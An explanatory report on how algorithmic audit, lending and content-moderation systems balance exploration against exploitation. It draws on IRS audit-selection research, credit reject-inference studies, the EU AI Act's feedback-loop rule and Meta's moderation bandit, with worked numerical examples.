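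In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Working with the IRS, they used research audits from 2006 to 2014 and 500 pieces of information from each return. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The choices in the first two years were random. Because the IRS had already audited every return in the data, the researchers knew the audit result for any return a method could choose.

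Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The system selects a set number of returns with the highest predictions.
3. It converts each prediction r into a score, for example 1/(1 + e^(−α(r − κ))), where κ is the lowest prediction that would earn an audit under the greedy rule. The operator chooses α. A value near zero makes the scores almost equal, and a high value favours the returns with the largest predictions.
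4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins.
5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return at random from that bin.
6. After the audits, it estimates the average underpayment by inverse-probability weighting and retrains the model.

Suppose three bins hold 1,000, 500 and 100 returns and have average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 (invented figures). The system draws the last bin 60% of the time, so each return in it is 60 times as likely to be picked on a given draw as one in the first bin. Every return still has a known chance above zero of being picked, as the weighting requires. The operator can also set a minimum chance for each bin.

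The researchers ran each method on 20 random subsets of the data. The table gives the results for the settings with the highest revenue, plus a steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. "Bias" is the average error in the estimate of average underpayment, and "spread" is the standard deviation of that error. An audit "found nothing" if it changed the tax by less than $200.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found nothing |
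|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Apart from fully random selection, the methods raised revenues too close to distinguish statistically and placed similar burdens on compliant taxpayers. Over nine years and 5,400 audits, Adaptive Bin Sampling at its highest-revenue setting led to about 60 more fruitless audits than the greedy rule, and fully random selection led to about 840 more than Adaptive Bin Sampling. Most of the burden of random audits therefore comes from making every selection without regard to risk, and a modest amount of exploration adds little.

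Henderson and colleagues consider the greedy rule's bias unacceptable for many public uses, where agencies need statistically valid estimates. But an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31% for the highest-revenue version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, which is unbiased, 19% for the greedy rule and 10% for ε-greedy. If errors were independent from year to year, averaging nine annual estimates would reduce the unbiased method's error to about 10%, while the greedy rule's 16% bias would remain.

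The greedy rule's high revenue may also depend on the set-up. Tax returns vary widely, and the rule chose from a sample that the IRS had already drawn at random. Henderson and colleagues caution that the rule might not explore enough in a larger population.

The choice of method also affects who gets audited. Methods that found more revenue tended to select people with higher incomes. UCB, which favours uncertain cases, audited people earning more than $1 million especially often, yet found no more tax than the greedy rule. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, so UCB selected these taxpayers even when another audit might not reduce the uncertainty.

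### What the IRS has done since

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its audit selection, but would not use any of the paper's models directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS cut its research sample from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to roughly 4,000 in most later years. For 2019, the IRS tried a new AI-based selection process alongside the old one, then dropped the old one.

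The new process draws two samples. The first contains 1,500 returns. To draw it, a model groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of non-compliance, and the IRS picks at random within each group, so every return has a chance of being selected. The second contains 2,500 returns and concentrates on those likely to produce a large change in tax. This deployed system keeps exploration and targeting in separate samples, whereas Adaptive Bin Sampling combines them.

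The smaller sample spares thousands of people a research audit each year, but IRS officials told GAO that it makes the tax-gap estimate less certain. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. With simple random sampling, a fivefold cut would make the standard error about 2.2 times as large.

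Staff cuts have since reduced both kinds of audit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time. Officials warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to retrain the models. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* reports that audit revenue fell from $10 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025, after about 3,600 tax examiners left. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (June 2026) still urges the IRS to evaluate how well its models select high-income returns, partly to reduce the burden on compliant taxpayers.

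The public estimate is also out of date. The IRS had planned to publish new tax-gap figures in summer 2026, but Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, reported in September that the IRS had postponed them. In mid-November the latest estimate was still $606 billion for 2022, after subtracting late payments and money collected through enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

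### Checking a cap and checking a random rate

An outsider can check a hard cap by counting, without understanding the model or seeing its estimates. If a district may receive at most 40 places, a log entry showing a 41st proves a breach. The auditor needs a complete log and a fixed definition of each option, since an operator could evade the cap by splitting one district into two. A cap on probabilities is harder to check, because an option capped at a 75% chance in each round will still quite often win eight rounds out of ten.

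A random exploration rate has the same difficulty. Suppose an operator promises to explore in 5% of decisions but explores in only 3%. Over 400 decisions, the promised rate gives 20 explorations on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and the actual rate gives 12, with a standard deviation of 3.4. An auditor who flags any operator with 12 or fewer explorations would wrongly accuse an honest one about 4% of the time and miss this one 42% of the time. She would need about 1,000 decisions to hold both error rates to 5%, and about 20,000 to distinguish a 5% exploration rate from 4.5% at the same error rates.

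Even the right count doesn't prove that the choices were random. An operator could hand-pick the safest-looking 5% of the applicants it would normally refuse and label them as exploration. The rate would be correct, but the results would make the normally refused applicants as a group look safer than they are.

Recorded random seeds would solve much of this problem. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A checkable version of exploration could work like this:

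1. Before the period begins, the operator and the auditor each contribute a secret number, and the two together form the seed. Both publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their number, which prevents them from changing it later.
2. For each case, the system combines the seed with a case number that the operator can't choose, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below 0.05, the system must explore. It uses a further number from the same seed to pick the option.
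4. Afterwards, the operator and the auditor reveal their numbers, and the auditor recalculates every draw.

A single mismatch then proves a breach, as with a cap. An operator that secretly used a 3% rate would be caught whenever a draw fell between 0.03 and 0.05. The chance that no draw would fall in that range in 400 decisions is about 0.03%.

The operator must not know the full seed while it can still influence the cases, or it could arrange for a favoured applicant to receive an exploratory draw. A third party could hold the auditor's number and make the draws as cases arrive.

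Seeds are also of limited use if nobody can rerun the rest of the system. To check a draw from Adaptive Bin Sampling, an auditor would have to reconstruct the predictions, scores and bins from the day of the draw. In 2024 GAO found that no set of IRS documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the new selection models. GAO reported that by August 2025 the IRS had completed most of the missing documentation but had put its work on a process for validating the models on hold because of competing priorities.

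Checking whether the safeguard achieves its purpose takes longer still. GAO warned that, because of statistical variability, the IRS might need years to find out whether its new sampling was meeting its objectives. Rerunning the selection from its random seed can prove within minutes that the agency drew its sample as promised, but judging whether the sample was large enough to correct the model's mistakes requires the audit results.

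## Lending: learning about applicants who would be refused

A lender can check whether it refuses the wrong people by approving some applicants regardless of their scores and seeing who repays. Kreditech, a German online lender later known as Monedo, made 1,967 small loans this way. Researchers have since used the results to test how much a lender can learn about refused applicants without such an experiment.

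### Loans granted without scoring

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes 59,593 applications to the lender Kreditech for consumer micro-loans. Kreditech accepted 39,579 of them in the usual way and refused 18,047. It granted the remaining 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, so this sample includes people Kreditech would normally have refused. In this sample, 66% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

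The 66% default rate covers all applicants, including those the model would have approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same loans, puts the lender's historical approval rate at 20–40%. If approved applicants default at 39%, the rest must default at 73–84% for the overall rate to be 66%. The model was therefore right about most of the people it refused, but roughly 16–27% of them would have repaid.

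Finding out which refused applicants would repay is expensive. The 2024 study assumes an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, with the lender recovering half of what a defaulter owes. On those terms, the lender loses an average of about $80 on a loan with a 66% chance of default, or about $158,000 on 1,967 such loans. This is an estimate, not the lender's actual loss, but it helps explain why such data are rare. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, the only earlier studies with similar data appeared between 2003 and 2007.

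### Guessing the missing outcomes

Most lenders try a cheaper method called reject inference, in which they guess whether refused applicants would have repaid and add the guesses to their training data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Other versions use a model trained on accepted customers to label each refused applicant as a likely repayer or defaulter.

The unscored loans made it possible to check whether this works. The 2019 paper measured each model by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen repayer as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

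| Treatment of refused applicants | Score on accepted customers | Score on unscored loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Guess selectively (the paper's method) | 0.736 | 0.807 |

Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter seemed to improve the model slightly when the researchers tested it on accepted customers, but on the unscored loans it did much worse than ignoring refused applicants. The researchers also compared 28 variants of their own method and found almost no correlation between a variant's performance on accepted customers and its performance on the unscored loans. A lender without random approvals could therefore pick the wrong model and have no way of noticing.

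The 2024 study developed the selective method further. The revised method first sets aside the refused applicants who least resemble accepted customers, because guesses about them are the least reliable. It also sets aside those who most resemble accepted customers, because they add little new information. A simple model then labels the cases it is most confident about, marking more of them as defaulters than as repayers. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until performance stops improving.

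On the unscored loans, this lowered the default rate among the applicants a model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%, averaged over approval rates of 20–40%. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate the improvement is worth $2.97 per loan. They describe reject inference as a hard problem with modest potential, and in their simulations it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to one-sided feedback.

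The method gains most from its filtering step, but this step also limits what it can discover. The filter is likely to remove a group that the lender has almost never approved, because those applicants look unlike the accepted customers. The guesses then improve the model's predictions for applicants who resemble existing customers, but not for the most neglected applicants.

Reject inference also has trouble when staff overrule the model for reasons missing from the data. In the simulations, an older statistical method that models approval and default together did better once staff changed more than about 20% of decisions. It did badly when they changed few or none, and a lender usually can't tell from its data which situation it is in.

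### Testing a model on the people it refuses

The larger benefit came from changing how the lender evaluates its models. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method that includes refused applicants in the test without pretending to know their outcomes:

1. An existing model gives each refused applicant a probability of default.
2. A computer draws a default or a repayment for each of them at random, using that probability.
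3. It measures the new model's performance on these simulated outcomes together with the real outcomes of accepted customers.
4. It repeats the draws and averages the results until the average settles.

A test on accepted customers alone can be far too optimistic, because the old model has already removed most of the difficult cases. In one set of simulations, such a test predicted that 1.4% of approved applicants would default, but the true figure was 21%. The new method roughly halved the error. On the real loans, it cut the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

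To estimate what this is worth, the researchers imagined a lender choosing what fraction of applicants to approve. A lender that underestimates defaults will approve too many. They estimated that the better test would gain the lender $29.27 per loan, which they describe as a profit improvement of about 8%. But $29.27 is 7.8% of the assumed $375 loan, so the percentage seems to refer to the amount lent, not to the previous profit. They also say that the gain is at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on the same loan. The figure is best read as a sign that better evaluation is worth several times more than better guessing.

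The random draws in this method don't count as random exploration, because nobody receives a loan. Suppose, for illustration, that the existing model gives everyone in some group a 95% chance of default when the true figure is 20%. Nearly all their simulated outcomes will be defaults, and a new model that correctly approves the group will look worse than one that refuses it. In simulations, even badly distorted probabilities gave a better overall estimate than leaving refused applicants out. But an estimate of the overall default rate can be good even when the estimate for one group is badly wrong, and only real loans to that group can reveal the mistake.

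### Acting on an optimistic guess

A lender can break the loop by acting on favourable guesses about applicants. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that temporarily adds each new applicant to its records as someone who repaid, retrains the model, and approves the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment.

If the records contain few similar people, adding one favourable entry can change the prediction, and the applicant gets a loan. If many similar people have already defaulted, their records outweigh the added entry and the system refuses. When an approved applicant defaults, that default enters the records and makes the system less likely to approve similar applicants.

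Like the upper-confidence-bound rules described earlier, the method explores where data are scarce and needs no random draws. On three benchmark problems, it matched or beat the greedy rule and ε-greedy. Among applicants whom the current model would refuse, it was three to five times as likely to approve those who deserved approval as those who did not.

In those tests, a default cost exactly as much as a repayment earned, but on real loans it costs much more. On the $375 loan assumed above, full repayment earns $65 in interest, while a default with no recovery loses $375. A lender would need almost six repayments to make up for one such default, so it has good reason to restrict the risks it takes to learn about applicants.

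### Exploring only near the threshold

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) limits the risk in two ways. An exploration probability determines how often the lender approves applicants who score below its usual threshold, and a lower bound sets the score below which it makes no trial loans.

An invented example shows why the lender needs trial loans. Suppose half of applicants would repay and half would default. Repayers' scores average 700 and defaulters' 600, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 50. If refusing a repayer costs as much as approving a defaulter, the best threshold is 650. But a lender that approves only people above 650 sees only the upper part of each curve, where defaulters average 676 and repayers 714. If it took these averages to be typical of all applicants, it would move its threshold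 to the midpoint, 695, and refuse 46% of the people who would repay instead of 16%.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the typical scores of both groups, which can lead it to set thresholds that are too high. Their remedy runs in rounds:

1. The lender calculates the best threshold from its current estimates of the two curves.
2. It sets the lower bound so that, by its current estimate, half the defaulters between the bound and the threshold score below a chosen reference point and half score above it. The reference point can be the defaulters' median score.
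3. It approves everyone at or above the threshold. It approves people between the lower bound and the threshold with the exploration probability, and refuses everyone else.
4. When the outcomes arrive, it keeps all the results from below the threshold, but only a random fraction of those from above it, equal to the exploration probability. Both sides then count in proportion to the number of people who applied.
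5. It moves its estimates to fit the new results and starts again, usually with a lower exploration probability.

Suppose the lender begins with both averages 20 points too high, at 620 and 720. Its threshold is 670 and its lower bound is 570. If its estimates were right, defaulters between those scores would have a median of 620. Their true median is about 612, so the lender lowers its estimate of the defaulters' average by roughly eight points after the first large batch. Later rounds bring the estimate closer to the true average of 600.

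The reference point determines how far below the approval cutoff the lender explores. Replacing the median with the score below which 60% of defaulters fall raises the lower bound in this example from 570 to about 602. The exploration probability applies only to applicants in the band, so the exploration rate across all applicants is lower than that probability. If 30% of applicants fall in the band and the probability is 10%, the lender explores with 3% of all applicants.

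#### When the correction works

The proof that this process eventually reaches the true values requires each curve to have a single peak and the lender to know everything about it except one number, such as its average. The exploration probability must also stay above zero, and in every round the threshold must lie between the estimated reference scores of defaulters and repayers. The analysis assumes that each applicant has a single score, although the researchers also tried the method on data with several features, which they combined into one score.

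The assumption about the curves is strong. If the lender knew their shape, a statistician could often work out the missing average from the approved loans alone, by allowing for the cutoff at the threshold. Trial loans are most valuable when the shape is in doubt, but then results from inside the band can't establish what happens below the lower bound. An applicant with a score of 500 may belong to a group that the scoring system misjudges, and the lender will never make the loan that would reveal the error.

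*Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) examines what a lender can guarantee about its error without assuming a shape for the distribution of applicants. If the lender never explores, part of the possible error comes from the refused applicants, and recording more approved loans doesn't reduce it. Approving some applicants between a lower bound and the usual cutoff removes the part that comes from that range, but the part from applicants below the bound remains.

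They also find that a little exploration may not improve the guarantee. In their numerical example, with 8,000 initial cases and 40,000 new ones, the guarantee improved only when the lender approved at least about 10% of the new cases in the band, or roughly 1,000 loans. At about 20%, it was nearly as good as if the lender had observed everyone in the band. The minimum exists because the proof estimates the band separately and then combines the pieces, which adds possible error. Fewer trial loans might still make the estimates more accurate, but the proof wouldn't show it.

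#### Bounded against unbounded exploration

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh compared their method, bounded exploration, with unbounded exploration, which can approve anyone below the threshold. In simulations with artificial data, both methods corrected the initial errors, but unbounded exploration was faster because it included applicants with lower scores. It also made fewer wrong decisions in total. Bounded exploration performed better only when the researchers gave each mistake a weight that rose exponentially with the applicant's distance from the threshold.

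The value of the lower bound therefore depends on how quickly losses grow as scores fall. If a default costs the same at any score, the bound mainly slows the learning. If applicants with very low scores default much more often or repay much less of what they owe, the bound prevents the most expensive trials. Moving the bound closer to the threshold reduced bad approvals during exploration but increased refusals of people who would have repaid.

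The researchers also tested the method on a set of FICO credit scores and on two sets of US census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The estimates, accuracy and one measure of fairness between groups all improved. The main exception was high earners in the smaller racial group of one census data set. There were only 1,080 of them, too few for the estimate to reach the true value, so a method that corrects itself in the long run can still fail a small group for the whole time it is in use.

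Fairness rules can also slow the process. If a rule lowers the threshold for a disadvantaged group, more of its members get ordinary loans immediately, but the band between the lower bound and the threshold narrows. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates for that group then improve more slowly.

#### A cap on bad loans

A lender may care more about how many bad loans it makes than about how low its approval standard is. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) limit the expected proportion of approved applicants who default, and let the lender explore within that limit in every round. They separate types of applicants with enough known outcomes from types with too few. Ordinary approvals from the first group must meet a stricter limit, which leaves room for trial approvals from the second.

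Suppose the overall limit on defaults is 10% and ordinary approvals have a 5% default rate (invented figures). With 1,000 ordinary approvals, 50 borrowers default. The lender can then approve 55 people it knows nothing about, because even if all of them default, the total is 105 defaults out of 1,055 loans, just under 10%. If some of them repay, the lender can approve more.

This arrangement combines the two safeguards by exploring under a cap on losses. It guarantees that every type of applicant eventually gets some trials, so no group is permanently excluded for falling below a lower bound. Keswani and colleagues criticise an earlier version of bounded exploration for needing strong assumptions about how applicants' features are distributed. On two public data sets, their own method found more of the people who deserved approval in every group, with a small loss in overall performance.

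The method requires the lender's existing policy to already meet the limit. Kreditech's accepted customers had a default rate of 39%, so a lender in its position could not start with a 10% limit. It would first have to become much more selective, which would leave even more applicants without known outcomes.

### Small first loans

A lender can also cap the size of each exploratory loan, which limits how much it can lose in obtaining each new record.

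Suppose a lender makes 200 trial loans, 20% of the borrowers default, and it recovers nothing from them (invented figures). The 40 defaults cost $40,000 if each loan is $1,000, but only $8,000 if each is $200. If people default equally often on both sizes, the smaller loans provide the same information at a fifth of the cost.

A $200 loan is easier to repay than a $1,000 loan. Suppose a third of the people who would default on the larger loan would still repay the smaller one. A default rate of 20% on $200 loans would then correspond to 30% on $1,000 loans. Making more $200 loans would measure their default rate more precisely, but it would not show that the rate on $1,000 loans is 30%.

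The lender can find out by raising the limit in stages. Of the 200 borrowers given small loans, 160 have repaid. If the lender now lends each of them $1,000, 20 will default and it will lose another $20,000. Its total loss is then $28,000, and it knows that 60 of the original 200 can't manage the larger loan. It would have learned the same thing by lending everyone $1,000 at the start, but would have lost $60,000. However, the staged approach takes two loan periods, and borrowers who expect a larger loan later have an extra reason to repay the first one, so they may repay it more reliably than they usually would.

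Yang and colleagues include small loans in their model as a cheaper, less reliable kind of trial. The model correctly classifies anyone who fails to repay a small loan as a bad risk for a full-size one. It classifies anyone who repays as a good risk, although a fraction γ of the bad risks also repay. Assuming bell curves of equal width, they prove that, on average, full-size trial loans bring the next threshold at least as close to the best one as small loans do.

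They also give a condition under which small loans cost less overall, despite the slower learning. The model has two periods. The lender explores in the first and uses what it has learned in the second. Small loans are cheaper if

(1 − N₂/N₁) × [Dq − M(1 − q)] ≥ d(1 − γ)q.

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two periods, and q is the fraction who would default on a full-size loan. D and d are the losses from a default on a full-size loan and a small loan, respectively, and M is the loss from refusing someone who would have repaid.

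Suppose half the applicants would default, a large default costs $1,000, a small one costs $200, a lost customer costs $200, and γ is one half (invented figures). The condition becomes (1 − N₂/N₁) × 400 ≥ 50, so the second period can have at most 87.5% as many applicants as the first. In general, when defaults cost more in total than lost customers, the condition requires the second period to have fewer applicants than the first unless small loans lose nothing. But a lender usually hopes to apply what it learns to many more people than it tested. The theorem doesn't guarantee that small loans are cheaper in that case, though they may be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

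A high γ lowers the cost of the trial because fewer small loans default, but it also makes repayment weaker evidence that someone can handle a large loan. If everybody repays the small loan, the trial costs nothing and provides no information about who would default on a larger one.

### What lenders have designed and used

Kreditech approved 1,967 loans without scoring, but the two studies used them to test models, not to train them. Affirm, an American company that offers instalment loans to shoppers, has described a system that would use such loans for both testing and training. The description is in a patent application, *System, Method and Apparatus for Adaptive Exploring Lending Model Improvement* (Wu and Kumar, 2024), which does not establish that Affirm uses the system.

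The system would sort refused applicants into bands by how far they fell below the threshold, then approve some at random from each band. In the application's example, 80% of the trial loans go to the band just below the threshold, 19% to the next band and 1% to a third band. A computer would look for characteristics that distinguish the people who repay, and the lender would adjust or replace its model to favour applicants with those characteristics.

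Unlike a strict lower bound, this design keeps a very small chance of learning about riskier applicants. Out of 1,000 trial loans, ten would go to the third band. If 70% of people in that band would repay, an estimate of the repayment rate from ten loans would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

The proposed test of the new model also has a weakness. It checks only whether the new model approves more of the refused applicants who went on to repay, so a model that approved everybody would pass. To tell whether the new model is better, the lender would also have to count how many defaulting trial borrowers the new model would approve, preferably on loans not used to adjust it.

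Concentration limits have a different purpose from these measures. A bank may cap its lending to one borrower, industry or region so that a single failure or local slump can't ruin it. This limit is useful even if every estimate of default risk is correct, because borrowers in the same industry often get into trouble together. But a bank that reaches its limit on property loans can move the money into car loans and keep refusing the same kinds of applicant.

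### The European duty to address feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

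The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud. The duty therefore applies to consumer lending systems that keep learning. The entry covers only natural persons, so it excludes models that score companies.

Lenders don't have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force from 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for the listed uses, including credit scoring, in its summary of the *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

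The wording fits some lenders better than others. A model that updates itself after each repayment clearly continues to learn. Many lenders could instead freeze a model, use it for a year and then train a replacement on the loans it approved. The same one-sided feedback would pass from each model to the next, but it is less clear that any single model continues to learn while in use.

Article 15 also doesn't require a specific remedy, such as random approvals, a minimum share for any group or a particular exploration rate. A lender could try to comply with reject inference alone, but its guesses about refused applicants would still come from a model trained on the people it had approved.

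## Content moderation queues

A platform learns for certain whether a post breaks its rules only when a person examines it, and people can examine very few posts. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that in late 2021 about 15,000 reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checked over two million items a day. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a figure of about 60 billion Facebook posts a month in 2023. By those figures, reviewers check roughly one post in a thousand.

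Classifiers, models that score posts for the risk of a violation, select many of the posts that reviewers see. The reviewers' decisions, or labels, then become training data for the classifiers. If a classifier underrates the risk of some kind of harmful post, few of those posts reach a reviewer, and the classifier gets few labels that could correct it. User reports also add posts to the queue, but only posts that somebody objects to.

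The loop is weaker where people choose what to review. *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, a 2025 study of Reddit, finds that moderators order their queues in many ways. Some begin with user reports and others with posts that an automatic filter has caught.

Exploration has a smaller downside here than in lending, because reviewing a harmless post takes a little of a reviewer's time, whereas a bad trial loan loses money. But every exploratory review makes other posts wait, and harmful ones may stay up in the meantime.

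### Starved queues at Facebook

In *QUEST*, Facebook researchers (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describe a simulator for testing changes to the company's review system before making them. The system sorted review jobs into queues by features such as language and suspected violation, and grouped the queues into segments. Each reviewer could work only on certain queues.

Under strict ranking, a free reviewer takes a job from the highest-ranked queue that has any. Makhijani and colleagues warn that this can starve a queue if its reviewers can also work on a higher-ranked one. The lower-ranked queue gets no reviews as long as the higher-ranked one never empties.

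The alternative is a percentage rule. With a 60:40 split between two queues, the system picks the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40% whenever both have jobs, then takes the most important job in the chosen queue. This caps the first queue's average share at 60% and guarantees the second an average of 40%. If one runs out of jobs, the other can use all the reviewers, so the limit doesn't leave anyone idle.

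The researchers compared the two approaches in a simulated market with 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C. A job's value reflects the bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes, and most of the valuable jobs were in A and C. Strict ranking put A first, B second and C last. The percentage rule gave 60% of picks to A and C together, with A ahead of C, and 40% to B.

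Strict ranking produced more value when reviewers were scarce, because nearly all of them worked on A. With more reviewers, the percentage rule did better, because some of them reached C. Jobs in A always finished sooner under strict ranking. The published plots use simulated data with disguised scales, so they show which rule did better but not by how much.

An invented example shows why the result reverses. Suppose A receives 50 jobs an hour worth 10 points each, B receives 60 worth 2 points each, and C receives 40 worth 8 points each. The table gives the average number of reviews under each rule.

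| Reviews available per hour | Rule | A | B | C | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Strict ranking | 40 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 40 | 60:40 rule | 24 | 16 | 0 | 272 |
| 100 | Strict ranking | 50 | 50 | 0 | 600 |
| 100 | 60:40 rule | 50 | 40 | 10 | 660 |

The percentage rule does better at high capacity because it puts C jobs ahead of some of B's less valuable jobs. A strict ranking of A, then C, then B would earn 840 points, more than either. The Facebook comparison therefore shows that a percentage rule can limit the damage when the ranking is wrong, not that picking queues by chance is better than ranking them well.

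The rule also protects only the groups it names. C has no share of its own, so it gets nothing whenever A can fill the 60%. Within each queue, the system still takes the highest-ranked post, so one that the classifier underrates can wait indefinitely behind newer ones.

Another formula in the study addresses that second problem. It sets a job's priority to

probability of escalation + α × (a term that grows with waiting time).

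A higher α makes old jobs gain priority faster. In the simulations, this reduced the number of jobs that missed their deadline but made urgent ones wait longer. It can help only posts that are already in a queue, not those that no classifier has flagged and no user has reported.

### How Meta's bandit explores

Before Meta used a bandit, it gave each type of violation its own risk score and a fixed amount of reviewer time. Avadhanula and colleagues say this system could not keep up with changes in what people posted. Meta then adopted WPIE, a single model for all violations, which worked better overall but was less precise on particular types and explored new types too little.

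The system that Meta deployed next combines many risk models, including simple handwritten rules. Their scores aren't directly comparable, since 0.8 from one model may indicate much more danger than 0.8 from another. The bandit works as follows:

1. It divides each model's scores into ranges. For each range, it uses past reviews to estimate how much severity a point of score represents.
2. It adds a UCB-style bonus for uncertainty to that estimate.
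3. It multiplies each of a post's scores by the matching total and keeps the highest result as the post's predicted severity.
4. It ranks posts using predicted severity and how fast they are likely to gain views.
5. When a reviewer has judged a post, the result goes into the next update. Updates happen every five minutes.

The bonus for one range of one model is

σ × √(log(1/δ) / S),

where σ measures how noisy the results are, δ sets how cautious the system is, and S is the sum of the squared scores of reviewed posts in that range. Older posts count for less in S. If reviewers stop seeing posts that a particular model flags, S shrinks and the bonus grows, so the system eventually tries that model again. This avoids the problem of rules that explore less and less as they age.

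As an invented example, suppose each point from an established model is worth 5 units of severity plus a bonus of 0.2, and each point from a new rule is worth 3 units plus a bonus of 4. One post scores 0.8 on the established model and another scores 0.8 on the new rule, so their predicted severities are 0.8 × 5.2 = 4.16 and 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. If both are gaining views equally fast, a reviewer sees the second post first, although its best estimate without the bonus is lower (2.4, compared with 4 for the first).

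Meta used this to respond to racist emojis aimed at Black footballers after the 2021 European Championship final. Staff wrote a rule for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football, and the bandit could quickly learn how reliable it was. But people had to notice the trend first. Because the bonus multiplies a score, a post that every model scores at zero stays at zero, however uncertain the system is. The bandit explores among its risk models and doesn't sample posts that all of them miss.

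#### What the 13% gain measures

Meta compared the bandit with WPIE between 9 and 20 August 2021, in a test that covered more than two million reviews. The bandit raised "integrity value" by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. For a single post, this value is

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity,

and severity is zero if the post breaks no rule. The total covers all posts sent for review. A 13% gain therefore means that the same reviewing capacity dealt with posts that were more harmful, more widely seen or both. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to match it.

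The measure leaves out harmful posts that neither system sent to a reviewer. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration either, because the bandit also combined and updated its models differently from WPIE. A version of the bandit with the bonus set to zero would have separated these effects.

### When optimism collects no labels

Lykouris and Weng argue that a UCB rule can fail in moderation because it counts only a review's benefit for the post under review. The label from that review also improves automatic decisions about similar posts that no one will review.

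In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. The system can see the post's type but not how harmful it is. It decides whether to leave the post up, whether to send it to the review queue and which waiting post a reviewer should take next. A reviewer always judges correctly and reverses any mistake. Until a reviewer does so, a wrong decision causes a loss in every period of the post's lifetime.

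If the system knows how harmful each type is on average, it can weigh the benefit of a review against the delay to other posts. The algorithm for this case, BACID, sends a post of type k to the queue if

β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k.

Here r_k is the expected loss per period if the system relies on its automatic decision, ℓ_k is the post's lifetime and Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime. The rule acts as a hard cap on each type's queue, with a higher cap for types that benefit more from review. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the queue that is longest after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type.

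When the averages are unknown, an optimistic version replaces r_k with the highest value that the data plausibly allow. One of the paper's simulations shows how this goes wrong. Half of text posts are harmful, and each text post stays relevant for 10,000 periods. 95% of videos are harmful, and each video stays relevant for 1,000 periods. Only text posts arrive at first, so the text queue is full by the time videos appear.

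With these settings, β is about 0.007. Even when the estimated benefit of reviewing a video is as large as possible, the system stops admitting videos once eight are waiting. The text queue usually holds more than 30 items, and reviewers always take from the longer queue, so they never review a video.

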